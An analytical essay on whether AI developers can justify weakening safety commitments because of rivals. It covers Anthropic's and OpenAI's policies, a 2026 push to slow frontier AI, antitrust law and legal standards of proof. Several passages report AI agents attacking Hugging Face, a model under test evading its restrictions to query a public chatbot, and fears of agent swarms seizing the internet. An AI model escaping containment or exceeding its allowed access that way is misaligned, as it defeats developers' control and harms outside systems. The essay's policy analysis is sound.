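Anthropic's best defense is that it couldn't apply the old promises reliably. Its models did well enough on most of the quick tests of biological knowledge that it could no longer show they were safe, but those results didn't show they were dangerous either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials ended. An earlier requirement to test models every three months had led staff to favor frequent tests over thorough ones. Anthropic could also have kept its promise in name by making the higher safety levels easy to meet, but it said it decided against this because it would have undermined the policy's purpose.

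The new policy also gives the public more to check. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself a deadline of January 2027 to become at least as good at finding weaknesses in its chemical and biological weapons filters as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it reached this goal in October, after comparing an automated system with several months of outside attempts on its biological weapons filters. Anthropic chose the goal and graded itself, but the public would have seen if it had missed the deadline.

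This defense justifies rewriting the tests and publishing more about them, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic also had to give up its promise to pause. If AI companies are in an assurance game, a rival that believed the promise had some reason to hold back too, and a list of goals gives it much less reason to do so. Anthropic would still have had to revise any requirement that no company can meet alone, but it could have kept the promise for the other requirements, except when it could show that a rival was careless.

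### The two clauses under the tests

| Test | OpenAI's clause | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Drop if the rival drops? | Allowed, not required | Left open |
| Prefer all keep to all drop? | Yes, says OpenAI | Yes, says Anthropic |
| Keep if the rival keeps? | Implied | Promised for highly capable models |
| 1. Keeping it costs real ground | No proof required | Not shown for ASL-3, expected later |
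| 2. Rivals won't match it | OpenAI must confirm it first | Forecast |
| 3. The loss harms public safety | Not claimed | Claimed, but not yet the case |
| 4. No milder remedy | Not considered | Must report its efforts to get regulation |
| 5. No wider than necessary | One type of capability, no end date | All higher levels, in advance |

Both companies describe themselves as players in an assurance game. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for harmonized rules and for developers and governments to control the pace of AI together. Anthropic wants outside bodies to decide whether each developer's safety arguments are good enough. These statements are easy to make, so they don't rule out a prisoner's dilemma.

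The two companies also rely on different versions of the argument. Anthropic claims a public necessity, while OpenAI's clause depends only on futility, which is easier to establish but justifies less. A company has little reason to remove even a nearly useless safeguard if keeping it does little harm to the business, so OpenAI should also have to show that the safeguard is putting it at a real competitive disadvantage.

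A careless rival doesn't excuse either company from obeying the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its obligations under a California law and the EU's code of practice for AI, says it won't deploy a model whose remaining risks are unacceptable unless it adds measures that reduce them enough. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each failure to follow the framework it publishes under the law. California's rule is weak because OpenAI still decides what level of risk is acceptable, but it also applies to the company's main American rivals. A stricter version would reduce the need for clauses about competitors.

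OpenAI and Anthropic differ most in what they promise when they don't know how careful a rival is. OpenAI keeps its requirements unless it confirms that a rival is careless. Anthropic commits to a delay only if it is well ahead or has strong evidence that its rivals are careful.

Suppose there is one rival, equally likely to be careful or careless, and that conclusive evidence is available 30 percent of the time in either case. OpenAI could relax its requirements 15 percent of the time and would be bound by them the other 85 percent. Anthropic would be bound only 15 percent of the time. Anthropic might choose to be careful anyway, and OpenAI's requirements are vague enough that they may not constrain it much. But AI companies keep a lot secret, so they are usually uncertain about their rivals. Anthropic could make its commitment much stronger by promising to delay unless it had strong evidence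 that a particular competitor was careless, and by letting an outside evaluator judge that evidence.

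## The attempt to slow frontier AI together in 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the leading AI companies to slow down, and within days the heads of two rivals said they agreed. What happened that autumn is the best evidence so far on whether AI companies follow when one of them holds back. Companies quickly copied a safeguard that was easy to adopt, but it is much less clear that any of them slowed down because a rival had.

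### The call and the replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had shown how far such systems could go against their developers' wishes. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two would now be very useful.

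He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first. It had earlier argued that a pause by one company alone "would change who the front-runner is" but achieve little else, according to a passage quoted in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026).

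Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied within a day. He agreed about the need for pacing and promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI, in a post reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). He also said that focusing more on safety would have a downside but would be worth it (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026). Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer SpaceXAI, wrote only "Dario is right" (Constantin, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026), and neither he nor Altman promised to delay a model.

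At least some of the cooperation began before Amodei's public appeal. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that three days after the essay, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working for several weeks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis leads.

### The lawsuit and the White House accord

Amodei had also asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss safety. Governments would only have to permit the discussions, not take part in them. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI didn't intend to wait for an exemption or legislation.

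The government had granted no waiver by September 18, when four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, and want an injunction and triple damages. As Stan explains, the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports. It contains no leaked emails and doesn't allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake. The consumers treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as evidence of intent.

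On September 29, President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence" at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists the companies as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's company, and reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

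The accord creates no binding rules for now (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), and it did little to slow anyone down. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company that wanted no limits on its pace could have signed it, so the signatures are very weak evidence of what the companies want.

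### Evaluators inside the companies

The promise about evaluators led to more action. On October 15 Anthropic announced that six people from the evaluator METR had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company has also brought in the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organizations. These organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

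This is the clearest case of a rival following a unilateral step. Accepting evaluators is a smaller sacrifice than a delay, since a company gives up some secrecy and perhaps suffers some embarrassment but can still train whatever it wants. Evaluators could still make it easier to agree on a delay later, because rivals could verify that the delay was being kept.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic was therefore speeding up while its chief executive called for the industry to slow down. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would both race and ask for a common rule, so this isn't necessarily hypocritical. But any delay has to be compared with a much faster pace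 than before.

### What Anthropic delayed

On November 30 Amodei published a second essay, which proposed legislation and described what Anthropic had done on its own. Some headlines said that Anthropic had paused the release of a model, and others that it had delayed training one. It did both, and also restricted its own use of a model:

| What Anthropic held back | How long |
|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model, the first stage of training | At least six weeks, from November to January |
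| General release of new frontier models | Until its filters against misuse improve, with no date given |
| Full use of one frontier model inside the company | During further testing and work on monitoring, with no length given |
| Use of each new model that "advances the frontier" for research on its successors | 14 days after training, as an experiment |

The six-week delay applies only to pretraining. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Customers can still use Anthropic's current models (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

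*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. This may set the company back more than the six weeks, since many of them came from the teams that build its models.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay would use up almost half of its lead. But the delay is modest compared with Anthropic's recent acceleration. A company that doubles its pace but loses six weeks still does about 1.8 times as much work as the year before, and a delay in pretraining doesn't stop the rest of its research.

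Outsiders also can't tell what would have happened without the pause. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replies that employees would probably expose such a trick. METR's staff could check by comparing the planned start date and compute use with what actually happened.

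Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares, listed on November 19, rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. A delay that raises the share price may not be a costly signal. But one day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence, especially since rumors of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI had already paused some training before Amodei's first essay, as ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported on August 18. The two-week pause followed the Hugging Face attack and covered reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model learns by trial and error. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reported that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold afterward, while smaller ones continued.

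OpenAI paused training a second time after a model under test got around its restrictions on September 20 and sent queries to a public chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company stopped training its most advanced models until it had fixed the gap and tested the repair.

Neither pause is much evidence of whether OpenAI would slow down to match a rival, because OpenAI was also protecting itself. The second pause came two weeks after Altman endorsed pacing, but Kahn attributes it to the incident, not to the endorsement.

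OpenAI made a less forced decision when it ruled out selling shares to the public in 2026. According to Curry (2026), in *OpenAI's 2026 IPO Delay*, the company cited safety concerns, and the decision may have left more room for Anthropic's listing. A company can have other reasons to put off a listing, so this is at best suggestive evidence that safety motivated the decision.

### Mythos, and the exchange with Nathan Calvin

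Amodei's strongest example of a sacrifice for safety dates from before the autumn. Anthropic first had models of its Mythos class in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defense could use them. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei said the delay probably used up much of a several-month lead.

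He gave the example in a public argument with Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. On October 16, *Politico* had published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates thought the bill was weaker than the main one already before Congress, and that it would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Calvin wrote on October 19 that the company's response was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue.

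Two days later Amodei replied with a list of nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. They included the delay of Mythos, biological safeguards so strict that rivals use them as a selling point against Anthropic, and the company's role in California's AI safety law. He also conceded that the company could have handled some of Calvin's points better.

The list is good evidence that Anthropic sometimes gives up revenue for safety. But the dispute began over what Anthropic wanted Congress to require of everyone, and a company can make real sacrifices on its own while preferring a weak law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also judges the record as mixed. In his view, Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has less choice than it appears to.

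The leaked bill is valuable evidence because companies seldom expect the public to read such drafts. By November 30 Amodei was arguing that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. Anthropic may have meant this all along, or it may have changed its position in response to the criticism. If its next draft is as strict as the essay, its public and private positions will at least match.

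### Does antitrust law stand in the way?

A company that says it can't slow down because of its rivals may also say that the law forbids a deal with them. How far this is true depends on what the companies want to do together. The table gives a rough guide to the risk under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American law that prohibits agreements in restraint of trade.

| What companies might do | Legal risk |
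|---|---|
| Delay their own models | Very low, because it takes no agreement |
| Lobby together for a law | Very low, because the Supreme Court has protected this since 1961 |
| Share reports of accidents and attacks | Low if they leave out prices and product plans |
| Agree on common safety tests | Moderate, depending on whether the tests shut out competitors |
| Agree to develop AI more slowly | High |

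Antitrust law doesn't excuse a company for refusing to delay its own model or for opposing a law that would bind everyone. A company may also copy a rival's delay if it decides to independently. In Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behavior alone doesn't establish an agreement.

Antitrust law is an obstacle to a joint slowdown. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that competing on price would lead to shoddy and dangerous work, but the Court rejected the defense that competition itself was harmful. AI companies that agreed to slow down for safety would be making a similar argument.

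This is the strongest argument for a waiver. The agreement that might reduce the danger most is also the one a court is most likely to reject, and a company found to have cost its customers $1 billion would owe them $3 billion. The consumers' lawsuit also suggests that even discussing the subject in public is risky for companies. Congress could take longer to set a limit than Amodei thinks is safe.

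The case against a waiver is that companies have used cooperation to hold safeguards back. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls while they claimed to be developing them jointly. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. A waiver that lets AI companies talk without officials present would make that kind of deal harder to detect. It would also let the companies choose the limit themselves, although the public bears the risk.

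There are narrower options. A company can describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would challenge it, though a favorable answer doesn't stop customers from suing. Congress could also limit damages to the actual loss, as it did in 1984 for joint research ventures that notify the government. Or Congress could set the pace by law, so the companies wouldn't have to agree on anything. A private deal would still face a problem in Europe, because the EU stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, as Constantin explains. EU guidance offers some protection for standards that competitors write together, but only on sustainability.

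A company would be using antitrust law as a second excuse if it cited the law to explain why it wasn't doing things the law allows. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has quite done that. Both were apparently talking to Google DeepMind before anyone had a waiver, and both have since held back some of their own work. But they haven't published the agreement they would sign if they could. A company that sincerely wanted one could send the Justice Department a draft that names the limit, the companies it covers and who would check compliance.

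### What rivals did after each step

| Unilateral step | What happened next |
|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Mythos from February to June | By October, Anthropic says, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matches it at exploiting software flaws |
| OpenAI pauses some training in late July and again in September | Anthropic delays pretraining in November |
| Anthropic commits to outside evaluators on September 12 | OpenAI makes the same promise within a day and names its evaluators in November |
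| Anthropic announces its delays on November 30 | Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, propose limits on AI the same day |

The claim that rivals won't follow is false for commitments about evaluators and unproven for commitments to delay models. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman's essay suggested shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. OpenAI gives up much less by making these proposals than it would by postponing a model.

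Anthropic delayed after OpenAI paused, as one would expect in an assurance game. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, observes that OpenAI had been forced to slow down by about the same amount. But the order of events doesn't show that OpenAI's pauses caused Anthropic's delay. Both companies had seen AI agents break into other people's systems, and both faced voters who had turned against AI in the November elections. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside Anthropic's offices on the day it listed its shares. Any of this might have led Anthropic to delay even if OpenAI had never paused.

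A few weeks is also too short a time to learn much from a rival's failure to respond. Suppose an observer thinks an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma are equally likely, and that a rival has a 30 percent chance of announcing a matching delay within six weeks in an assurance game and a 10 percent chance in a prisoner's dilemma. The chance is low even in an assurance game because the rival may have no training run due to start and needs time to check that the first delay is real. If no announcement comes, the probability of an assurance game falls only from 50 to 44 percent. An announcement would raise it to 75 percent, but a rival could exaggerate what it had given up, or delay without announcing it.

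More time would help, particularly if evaluators could confirm each delay. The most informative event would be if a company made a costly delay soon after a rival did, without having suffered an incident and with no law about to force it. If companies repeatedly failed to match delays that evaluators had verified, that would be evidence that they won't slow down even when rivals do.

Dearnaley gives a reason for Anthropic not to stop alone. Suppose things have an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic develops advanced AI quickly, and 60 percent if anyone else does. Under this replacement claim, stopping permanently looks like a mistake, but a short delay may not be. If a delay reduced Anthropic's chance of leading from 50 to 40 percent, the inequality for total risk implies that it would still be worthwhile if it cut Anthropic's own chance of disaster from 20 percent to below 15. Nobody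 knows whether six weeks of work on security and alignment can reduce the risk that much.

### Would the rules protect Anthropic's lead?

Critics offer another reason a leading company might ask for a slowdown, which is to protect its lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made his proposal, and questions whether the industry should police itself. If everyone slows down equally, whoever is ahead stays ahead. Rules with high fixed costs could also burden rivals, especially small developers. Amodei's first essay said that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage, which a suspicious reader could take as an admission of a commercial motive.

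But that would be true of any common rule that solved a real dilemma, since its purpose is to let companies be careful without losing ground to each other. A better test is whether Anthropic would accept rules that burden the leader more than its rivals.

Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company can use a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Suppose Anthropic is 90 days ahead and the wait is 75 days. If every company has to wait after each new model, Anthropic keeps its 90-day lead. If only a model that advances the frontier triggers the wait, a rival that is catching up doesn't have to wait, and Anthropic's lead shrinks to 15 days. Anthropic's experiment uses the second version, which counts against the idea that it wants only to protect its position. But the experiment's wait is 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest one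 Amodei proposes for the law.

He also favors blocking the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds until their safeguards improve, and suggests a federal center could decide when. Such a rule would probably stop the leader first. It would then favor whichever company could satisfy the center soonest, and a company with a large safety staff might expect to do well. OpenAI's proposed limit on how intelligent AI may become would let companies that are behind catch up, which suits OpenAI if Karpf is right about who is winning. Both companies may be sincere, but neither is neutral about where the limits should be.

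Anthropic's argument for staying in front is weaker than its argument for common rules. Amodei says that Anthropic can raise industry standards more effectively if it leads, but concedes that leading also speeds up the field and that Anthropic could still raise standards to some extent from behind. Mowshowitz takes that concession as a reason to doubt that Anthropic needs to race for first place. If a longer delay would make its next model much safer, Anthropic would have to explain why the influence it gained by staying first outweighed the added safety.

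## Standards of proof and a procedure for testing the claim

American courts have judged excuses based on competition for about a century, and have had to decide who must prove what. Three of their doctrines are useful here, covering a precaution that most of an industry neglected, a price cut to match a rival's, and a merger to save a failing company.

### When a whole industry skips a precaution

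In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *T.J. Hooper* were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York when each lost a barge in a gale off New Jersey. A radio station had forecast strong winds about two hours before the tugs passed a sheltered anchorage, but neither tug had a working radio because the masters' own sets, which the court called "partly a toy," were out of order. Four other tows had already taken shelter at the anchorage after an earlier, milder forecast.

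In the Second Circuit case *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a tug owner that hadn't supplied radios argued that most other companies didn't either. Judge Learned Hand held the tugs liable anyway, writing that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission."

Hand didn't need that famous line to decide the case. One company supplied radios and the others had no settled practice, so the court could simply say that the careful company was right. The trial judge had found that radios were almost universal on coastal tugs, according to CaseBriefsCo's *The T.J. Hooper*. *Helling v. Carey* (1974) is a better example of a precaution that nearly everyone omitted. Eye doctors didn't routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, and the Washington Supreme Court held two of them negligent for following that practice.

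A claimant can't prove that a safeguard is unnecessary by pointing out that rivals do without it. Their practice is some evidence of what is reasonable, but the claimant still has to defend its own decision.

The comparison with competitive necessity is limited because a radio cost very little and nobody said that buying one would drive customers away. The court also ruled after the barges had sunk and could consider what four cautious masters had done, whereas someone deciding whether to relax a safeguard has no accident to examine. If the harm is large enough, the company responsible may be unable to pay for it.

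### Matching a rival's offer

The Robinson-Patman Act of 1936 limits when a seller can charge competing buyers different prices. A seller can defend a lower price by showing that it acted in good faith to match a competitor's. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Falls City Industries v. Vanco Beverage* (1983), the seller must have acted as a prudent businessman would when "responding fairly to what he reasonably believes is a situation of competitive necessity." Steuer (2023) argues that this opinion has had more everyday impact than any of the Court's others on the act.

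The Supreme Court's *Federal Trade Commission v. A. E. Staley Manufacturing Co.* (1945) shows what a seller has to prove. Staley made corn syrup in Decatur, Illinois, but charged buyers there as if it had shipped the syrup from Chicago, because its competitors priced that way. A buyer in Decatur paid 18 cents per hundred pounds for shipping that never happened. The Court held that a seller can respond to a particular competing offer but can't justify a whole pricing system by saying that its rivals use the same one, especially when theirs is unlawful.

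Staley had also let favored customers keep buying at the old prices after an increase. Salesmen, brokers and the customers themselves had said that rivals were doing the same, and Staley never checked. The Court required facts that would persuade "a reasonable and prudent person" that the rival offer existed.

The standard of proof doesn't require certainty. In *United States v. United States Gypsum Co* (1978), the Supreme Court held that a good-faith belief was enough. The Court listed evidence that could support such a belief, including similar reports from other customers, a customer's threat to leave, documents and market data. Mercury, which makes boat engines, offered evidence of this kind in a case that reached the Fifth Circuit. One of its research directors testified that a chain of dealers had turned Mercury down several times because its prices weren't competitive with a named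 rival's.

A seller may also only meet the competing price, not beat it. Similarly, a company that wants to relax a safety commitment should name the rival, describe what the rival has stopped doing, show how it knows this, and keep its own standards no lower than the rival's. Staley argued that the industry was moving this way, and lost.

A price cut at least benefits the customer who gets it, while a weaker safeguard can endanger people who bought nothing. The meeting-competition defense also covers only the seller's own need to match a rival's price. In *Standard Oil v. FTC* (1951), the Supreme Court allowed it even where the lower price injured competition. Price matching is also limited because sellers can't stay below cost for long. If ten developers may each match the least careful, all ten can end up at that level, and no comparable limit keeps it from falling further.

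### Proving that nothing milder would work

Regulators can block a merger that would substantially reduce competition, but they make an exception if one of the companies is about to fail. The Justice Department's *Rebuttal Evidence Showing That No Substantial Lessening of Competition Is Threatened*, part of the 2023 merger guidelines, sets out three requirements. The company must be likely to fail soon, it must have little hope of recovering through bankruptcy, and it must have looked in good faith for a buyer that would do less harm to competition. Losses and falling sales aren't enough by themselves, and the exception doesn't apply if the company has turned down a reasonable alternative offer.

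The requirements come from the Supreme Court's *Citizen Publishing Co. v. United States* (1969). In 1940 Tucson had two daily newspapers, the profitable *Star* and the *Citizen*, which was losing about $23,500 a year. They agreed to set prices together and pool their profits for 25 years. Their combined annual profit rose from $27,531 to more than $1.7 million by 1964.

When the government sued, the owners said the *Citizen* had been failing. The Court put the burden of proof on "those who seek refuge" in that defense, and the owners couldn't meet it. They had never tried to sell the paper, and one of them had been willing to cover its losses for a while. The Court also asked why the *Star* would have shared its profits with a rival close to collapse. This was a clever use of conduct as evidence, because the *Star* knew the *Citizen*'s prospects well and had money at stake.

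Justice John Marshall Harlan agreed with the result but thought the important decision was the one in 1953, when the papers extended the deal to 1990. By 1953, both papers had made money every year since 1940. Even if the original agreement had been necessary, the owners would have needed a new justification for extending it.

Applied literally to safety, the requirement of imminent failure would be too strict in some cases and too lenient in others. A careful developer might lose a lead that matters to the public while staying far from bankruptcy, so its claim would fail. The heater company in the earlier example could meet the requirement even if its bankruptcy would make no one less safe. It is more useful to require a claimant to look for a less harmful way out and keep a record of the search. This is harder to do for safety, because a company can put itself up for sale in a few months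 but may need years to find out whether a common rule is achievable.

### How sure to be

In most civil cases, the party with the burden of proof has to show that its claim is more likely true than not. That makes sense if a mistake in either direction is about equally bad. Suppose *q* is the probability that a safeguard really should go, *a* is the harm from dropping it wrongly, and *r* is the harm from keeping it wrongly. Dropping it is the better choice if

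*q* > *a* / (*a* + *r*).

If wrongly dropping the safeguard and wrongly keeping it are equally harmful, the threshold is 50 percent. If wrongly dropping it would do four times as much harm, the threshold is 80 percent. If wrongly keeping it would do four times as much harm, as might happen with a trial that delays a very effective drug, the threshold is 20 percent. Only harm to the public counts, so a claimant can't lower the threshold by adding its own lost sales to *r*.

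Nobody will know *a* and *r* precisely, but people can argue about their ratio before they see the evidence. The claimant should usually bear the burden of proof because it has most of the evidence and is asking for the change.

### Eight questions

| Question | Evidence | Who has the burden | Result of a bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. How much ground does the safeguard cost, beyond what it would cost if rivals kept it too? | Lost contracts, and forecasts from before the dispute | Claimant | Ends the inquiry if the difference is small |
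| 2. What do named rivals actually do? | Published tests, outside evaluators, regulators' records | Claimant, unless only a regulator can find out | Ends it if a rival has an equivalent safeguard or the claim rests on rumor |
| 3. Would relaxing the safeguard lower total risk? | Test and accident records, and rivals' likely responses | Claimant | Ends it if risk would rise or there is no estimate |
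| 4. Which milder remedies has the claimant tried? | Trials, offers to rivals, requests to regulators | Critics name a remedy, and the claimant shows why it fails | Ends it if an untried remedy would recover most of the lost ground |
| 5. Which common rule would it accept? | A specific text, private lobbying, amendments | Claimant | Raises the proof needed on the other questions |
| 6. Is the relaxation larger than the pressure requires? | Losses by product and market | Claimant | Shrinks the relaxation |
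| 7. When does it expire? | A date in the decision | Claimant, again at each renewal | No approval without a date |
| 8. What would restore the safeguard sooner? | Measurable triggers and an outside judge | Claimant proposes, and whoever approves decides | No approval without triggers |

A claimant that fails any of the first four questions can still argue that the safeguard is useless or too expensive, but it cannot cite rivals as a reason.

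The third question uses the risk inequality from the section on falling behind. It matters most when a claimant appeals to public necessity. A company that claims only private necessity can skip this question, but must then admit that it is asking the public to accept more risk for the company's benefit.

A company that opposes every common rule may be a hypocrite, but it can still be right about the risk, so its claim should still be tested. If it is right, refusing the relaxation would make the public suffer for the company's motives. But its opposition gives outsiders less reason to trust its forecasts, so they should ask for more independent evidence.

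OpenAI's four conditions for lowering its requirements cover much of the second and third questions, but not the fourth or the seventh.

### What changes with the user

A board can demand forecasts that outsiders never see, ideally ones that staff made before the rival acted. It can judge them by how accurate earlier forecasts were. If a sales team predicted that each of three safeguards would lose the company $100 million, and each lost about $40 million, the board should discount the team's fourth prediction.

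Directors should also ask who disagreed and which tests went badly, because management's recommendation might leave out objections like those at Instagram or results like Boeing's simulator test of MCAS. But directors answer to shareholders, so they may accept a private necessity.

Regulators can get evidence from every rival at once, which the companies can't safely do themselves. In the Gypsum case, manufacturers had phoned one another to check what prices they were offering particular customers. The Court saw little value in such calls, because a company winning customers with a secret discount has a good reason to lie about it. But if the companies agree to tell each other the truth, nobody gains by offering a discount, and prices stop falling.

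A regulator can collect the answers privately and publish only a summary. Suppose five developers each believe that the others test for two weeks, while the real figures are five, six, six, seven and eight weeks. Publishing the range would remove much of the pressure without naming anyone. The main weakness of this approach is that regulators sometimes argue from competitive necessity on behalf of their own industries, as the Basel rules show.

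Researchers can't compel anyone to answer, but they can observe what a company does over time. They can compare its public support for a rule with its lobbying, and check whether it restored the safeguard after its rivals adopted one. They should write down in advance what a sincere claimant would do, because almost any conduct can seem to fit a theory afterward. A company nobody has sued may look better only because its emails are still private. Without access to rivals' records, a researcher will often have to conclude that a claim is unproven, which is different from finding it false.

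### A developer wants to test for two weeks

Suppose an AI developer tests each new model for eight weeks after training and asks its board to cut this to two weeks because its main rival tests for two.

The developer's forecasts from last year put the cost of waiting at $40 million a week, or $240 million for the six weeks it wants to save. If the rival also tested for eight weeks, the developer would still lose $10 million a week by selling later. So $60 million of the loss would occur anyway, and the rival accounts for the other $180 million, which is enough to continue the test.

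With the rival's permission, an outside evaluator confirms that the rival tests finished models for two weeks. But the rival also spends three weeks testing nearly finished versions while training continues, so it tests for five weeks in total. The developer's description was accurate but incomplete, and under the "meet not beat" rule the developer couldn't justify testing for less than five weeks.

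The board then looks at the developer's last ten releases. Testers found 20 serious flaws in them, 11 in the first two weeks of testing, 6 in the next three weeks and 3 in the last three. Two weeks of testing would have missed 9 of these flaws, or 0.9 per release. The developer's safety team guesses that each missed flaw has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster, so the shorter tests would add about 1.8 percentage points to the risk from its model. The evaluator puts the risk from the rival's model at 4 percent.

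The board also considers a milder remedy, copying the rival by starting tests three weeks before training ends. This keeps eight weeks of testing and shortens the wait after training to five. The finished model may differ from the versions tested early, so the safety team adds 0.1 points to its estimate of the risk.

| Option | Chance that the developer leads | Risk if it leads | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
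| Keep eight weeks after training | 50% | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| Start three weeks early | 55% | 1.1% | 2.4% |
| Cut testing to two weeks | 60% | 2.8% | 3.3% |

The two-week plan fails the third question. It would lower total risk only if the rival's model carried a risk above 11.8 percent, almost three times the evaluator's estimate. Starting early lowers total risk slightly and, if the losses are spread evenly, recovers half of the $180 million.

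The result depends heavily on the safety team's guess that a missed flaw would cause a disaster 2 percent of the time. If the true figure were below about 0.56 percent, the two-week plan would lower total risk after all. The board should focus mainly on that number, and the developer has to show that it is low enough. The developer could start by checking what happened when it or other companies missed flaws in earlier releases.

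The developer does badly on the fifth question. Its lobbyists asked a legislature to delete a six-week minimum from a testing bill, saying that it would delay minor updates, but they never proposed exempting those updates. The board tells management to propose that exemption. The board also asks the evaluator to check the 0.1-point estimate for the early start, because it now trusts the company's figures less.

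After the evaluator confirms the estimate, the board approves the early start on three terms:

- It applies only to the general-purpose model. The developer also sells a model for biology laboratories, which has no competitor, and that one keeps the old schedule.
- It expires after two releases.
- The old schedule returns sooner if the rival starts testing finished models for eight weeks, or if a serious flaw appears after a release that the old schedule would probably have caught. The evaluator decides whether either has happened.

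### Objections

An inquiry takes time, and the safeguard may do harm in the meantime, which can include deaths, as the drug lag shows. A six-week review would also use up all the time saved by a proposal meant to save six weeks. Companies can avoid much of the delay by asking the eight questions months before a product is ready, and boards can decide faster when a relaxation is small and easy to reverse. In an emergency, the threshold for *q* may be much lower.

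An exception made for an emergency still needs an expiry date. American merger agencies refuse to treat an economic crisis as a reason for weaker enforcement because, as *Epic Fail* (Fishkin, Rafkin and Kuykendall, 2020) explains, they fear harm that would outlast the crisis.

It may also be impossible to verify what a secretive rival does. In the Gypsum case, Justice Lewis Powell argued that a seller who had tried every reasonable and lawful way to check a rival's offer should get the benefit of the doubt. The majority left that question open. Powell's rule seems sensible for discounts, because a mistaken discount does little harm. When a product is dangerous, a company that still has doubts about its rival's conduct should normally keep the safeguard. This is unfair to a company whose rival is reckless and good at hiding it. That company's best option is to ask a regulator to investigate,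 or to limit its claim to what outsiders can test, such as a model that the rival has released.

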